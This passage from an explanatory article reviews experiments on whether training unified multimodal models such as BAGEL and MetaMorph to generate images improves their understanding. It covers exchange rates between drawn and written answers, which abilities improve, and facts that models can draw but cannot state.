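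### How many drawn answers replace a written one?

The experiment also shows roughly how many drawn answers it takes to replace a written one. On Zoom-In, training on 100,000 drawn answers and then 1,000 written ones gave about the same accuracy as training on 10,000 written answers alone. On Jigsaw, it took 100,000 drawn answers and 3,000 written ones to match 10,000 written answers alone.

| Puzzle | Drawn answers added | Written answers saved | Value of one drawn answer |
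|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom-In | 100,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 written answers |
| Jigsaw | 100,000 | 7,000 | 0.07 written answers |

Each drawn answer was therefore worth less than a tenth of a written one. There are 24 ways to order four pieces, so a written answer carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a raw size of 6.3 million bits. If an example's value were proportional to its raw size, each drawn answer would have been worth more than a million written ones.

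But the raw size is misleading here, because the correct picture is a rearrangement of one the model has already received. Once the model can copy the pieces, only their order is uncertain, and specifying it takes the same 4.6 bits. Nearly all the rest is redundant, like the blank corners of MNIST digits, because the same simple rule accounts for it in every example. The experiment therefore compares two signals that carry the same amount of information about the puzzle. The model needs more examples to learn the puzzle from drawn answers, probably because most of the loss measures how accurately it reproduces pixels. Drawn answers also give it no practice in writing the order as numbers.

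The exchange rate is an average for these amounts of data. Drawn answers helped most when written ones were scarce, and helped less with 30,000 written answers. The rate also compares numbers of examples rather than computing time, and the model went through its 1,000 written answers 15 times. BAGEL had already learned from huge numbers of images and texts, so the rate is weak evidence of how much generation would help a network that starts from random weights. In practice, nobody would need to substitute drawn answers for written ones, because the program that shuffles the pieces can also output the correct order.

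### Which abilities improve?

Ge and colleagues then tested whether drawing helps with tasks that are less closely matched. They trained BAGEL on 50,000 examples of one of 19 drawing tasks, such as adding colour to a grey photograph, and then on 50,000 general questions and answers about images. They tested it on 9,444 questions covering 25 abilities and compared it with a copy that had skipped the drawing stage.

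| Ability tested | A drawing task that helped | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Putting shuffled pieces in order | Filling in a missing region | 7.2 |
| Putting shuffled pieces in order | Jigsaw | 6.8 |
| Judging real sizes and distances | Depth map | 3.8 |
| Counting | Drawing a box around a described object | 2.5 |
| Naming categories | Dividing a scene into regions by its surfaces | 1.2 |
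| Reading text in images | None | – |

The gains were largest for arrangement, distance and number, and very small for naming categories, the ability Hinton's slogan is about. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of masked autoencoders and DINO, in which predicting pixels helped more with measuring a scene than with naming what it contains.

The smallest gains may be due to luck. The main analysis tested 361 combinations of 19 drawing tasks and 19 abilities, each at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. If drawing had no effect, about nine combinations would still show a significant gain. Chance cannot plausibly explain why counting and judging distances each improved significantly with 12 of the 19 drawing tasks, but a lone gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence. The copy that skipped the drawing stage also had less training overall.

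The differences may arise because some pairs of tasks push the parameters in similar directions. Before either stage of training, the researchers measured the angle between the gradients for drawing and for answering questions, using a set of parameters in the understanding part of the model. A drawing task tended to help more when the two gradients were closer in direction, with a correlation of 0.53 over 133 pairs of tasks.

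### Does understanding help generation more than the reverse?

Several studies have found that learning to answer questions about images helps a model generate them, but that learning to generate images improves its answers much less. In *MetaMorph*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on different amounts of question-answering and image-generation data. The table shows the model's average score on nine tests that ask questions about images.

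| Generation examples | 1 million question examples | 4 million | 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| 1 million | 49.1 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| 4 million | 51.4 | 54.4 | 56.2 |

With 1 million question examples, adding 3.8 million more generation examples raised the score by 5.0 points, while adding 3 million more question examples raised it by 7.4. If the score rose steadily as question examples were added, about 2 million of them would have produced the same 5.0-point gain, so each generation example was worth about half a question example. The true value is probably lower, because the first examples added usually help most. With 7 million question examples, generation data added almost nothing to the score.

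Learning to understand images also helped the model generate them, and by a lot. Tong and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a score that is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. Training on 5 million generation examples alone gave an FID of 27.7, compared with 19.2 for training on only 5,000 generation examples plus the questions and other visual data.

However, this model learned to predict 64 lists of features from an existing image encoder, rather than pixels, and a separate diffusion model turned the predicted features into pictures. This method is closer to latent prediction than to the kind of generation Hinton had in mind. The encoder had also already learned to represent the content of images, so learning to generate them may have added little.

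*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) avoids part of this problem by training models of 2.3 billion parameters from random weights, in some versions directly on pixels. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of generation data to a fixed 50 billion tokens of understanding data did not clearly improve understanding, whereas adding understanding data to a fixed amount of generation data markedly improved the generated images. The trends were the same with raw pixels as with features from an existing encoder, although each experiment used a single random seed.

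The conflict with Ge and colleagues may be smaller than it appears. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* fine-tuned its models on 7 million question examples before testing them, using the same collection as Tong and colleagues. In Tong and colleagues' earlier study, generation data also added almost nothing with that many examples, though it helped with 1 million. In the puzzle experiment, it helped most with only 1,000. All three results fit the view that learning to generate is useful mainly when labelled answers are scarce.

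*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports better results from training on everything together than from training in stages, whereas training in stages worked better on the puzzles. Its models had to learn language and vision from scratch, while BAGEL had already learned both and was learning a narrow skill, so the best order may depend on what a network has already learned.

The effect of joint training also depends on the network's design. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) used pixels directly and found that joint training improved understanding but made generation worse when text and images shared all their parameters. Giving them separate parameters reversed both effects. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that understanding got worse when a model handled images as compressed pixels, but not when it used features that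 represent the images' content.

The most positive recent result also comes from predicting features. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict hidden representations of an image at increasingly fine scales. The model averaged 51.7 on 16 visual tests, compared with 46.4 for a model that learned only to understand images, and it also did better on text. But it had trained on 10 billion more tokens of images and text, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain came from learning to generate and how much from the extra data.

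These studies all concern what a model gains from learning to generate. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) instead examines whether a model answers questions better when it draws pictures while working on them.

### Facts that a model can draw but not state

A model may also be able to draw a fact correctly without being able to state it in words. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 350 invented facts, such as that the jersey of a fictional character called Arvenbrock has the number 10. The models learned to generate pictures of the jersey from prompts that never mentioned the number. The researchers then asked the models for the number in words, without showing them a picture.

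| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Random guessing | – | 16.0% |

SenseNova-U1 drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never stated it correctly. The test measured recall rather than vision, so the model might still be able to read the number from its own drawing. But the result is evidence against the idea that whatever a network learns by generating images is available for other uses.

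On Hinton's account, a few labels should be enough to make the connection. Li and colleagues tested this by adding written questions and answers about half of the characters and objects to the training data, then testing the models on the other half. Answers about shape and size improved, most clearly in SenseNova-U1. But the models answered 72% of jersey-number questions correctly for characters whose answers they had seen in writing, and none for the others. Training examples in which the model drew a picture, described it and then answered the question worked better on average, perhaps because they connected the drawing to the words directly.
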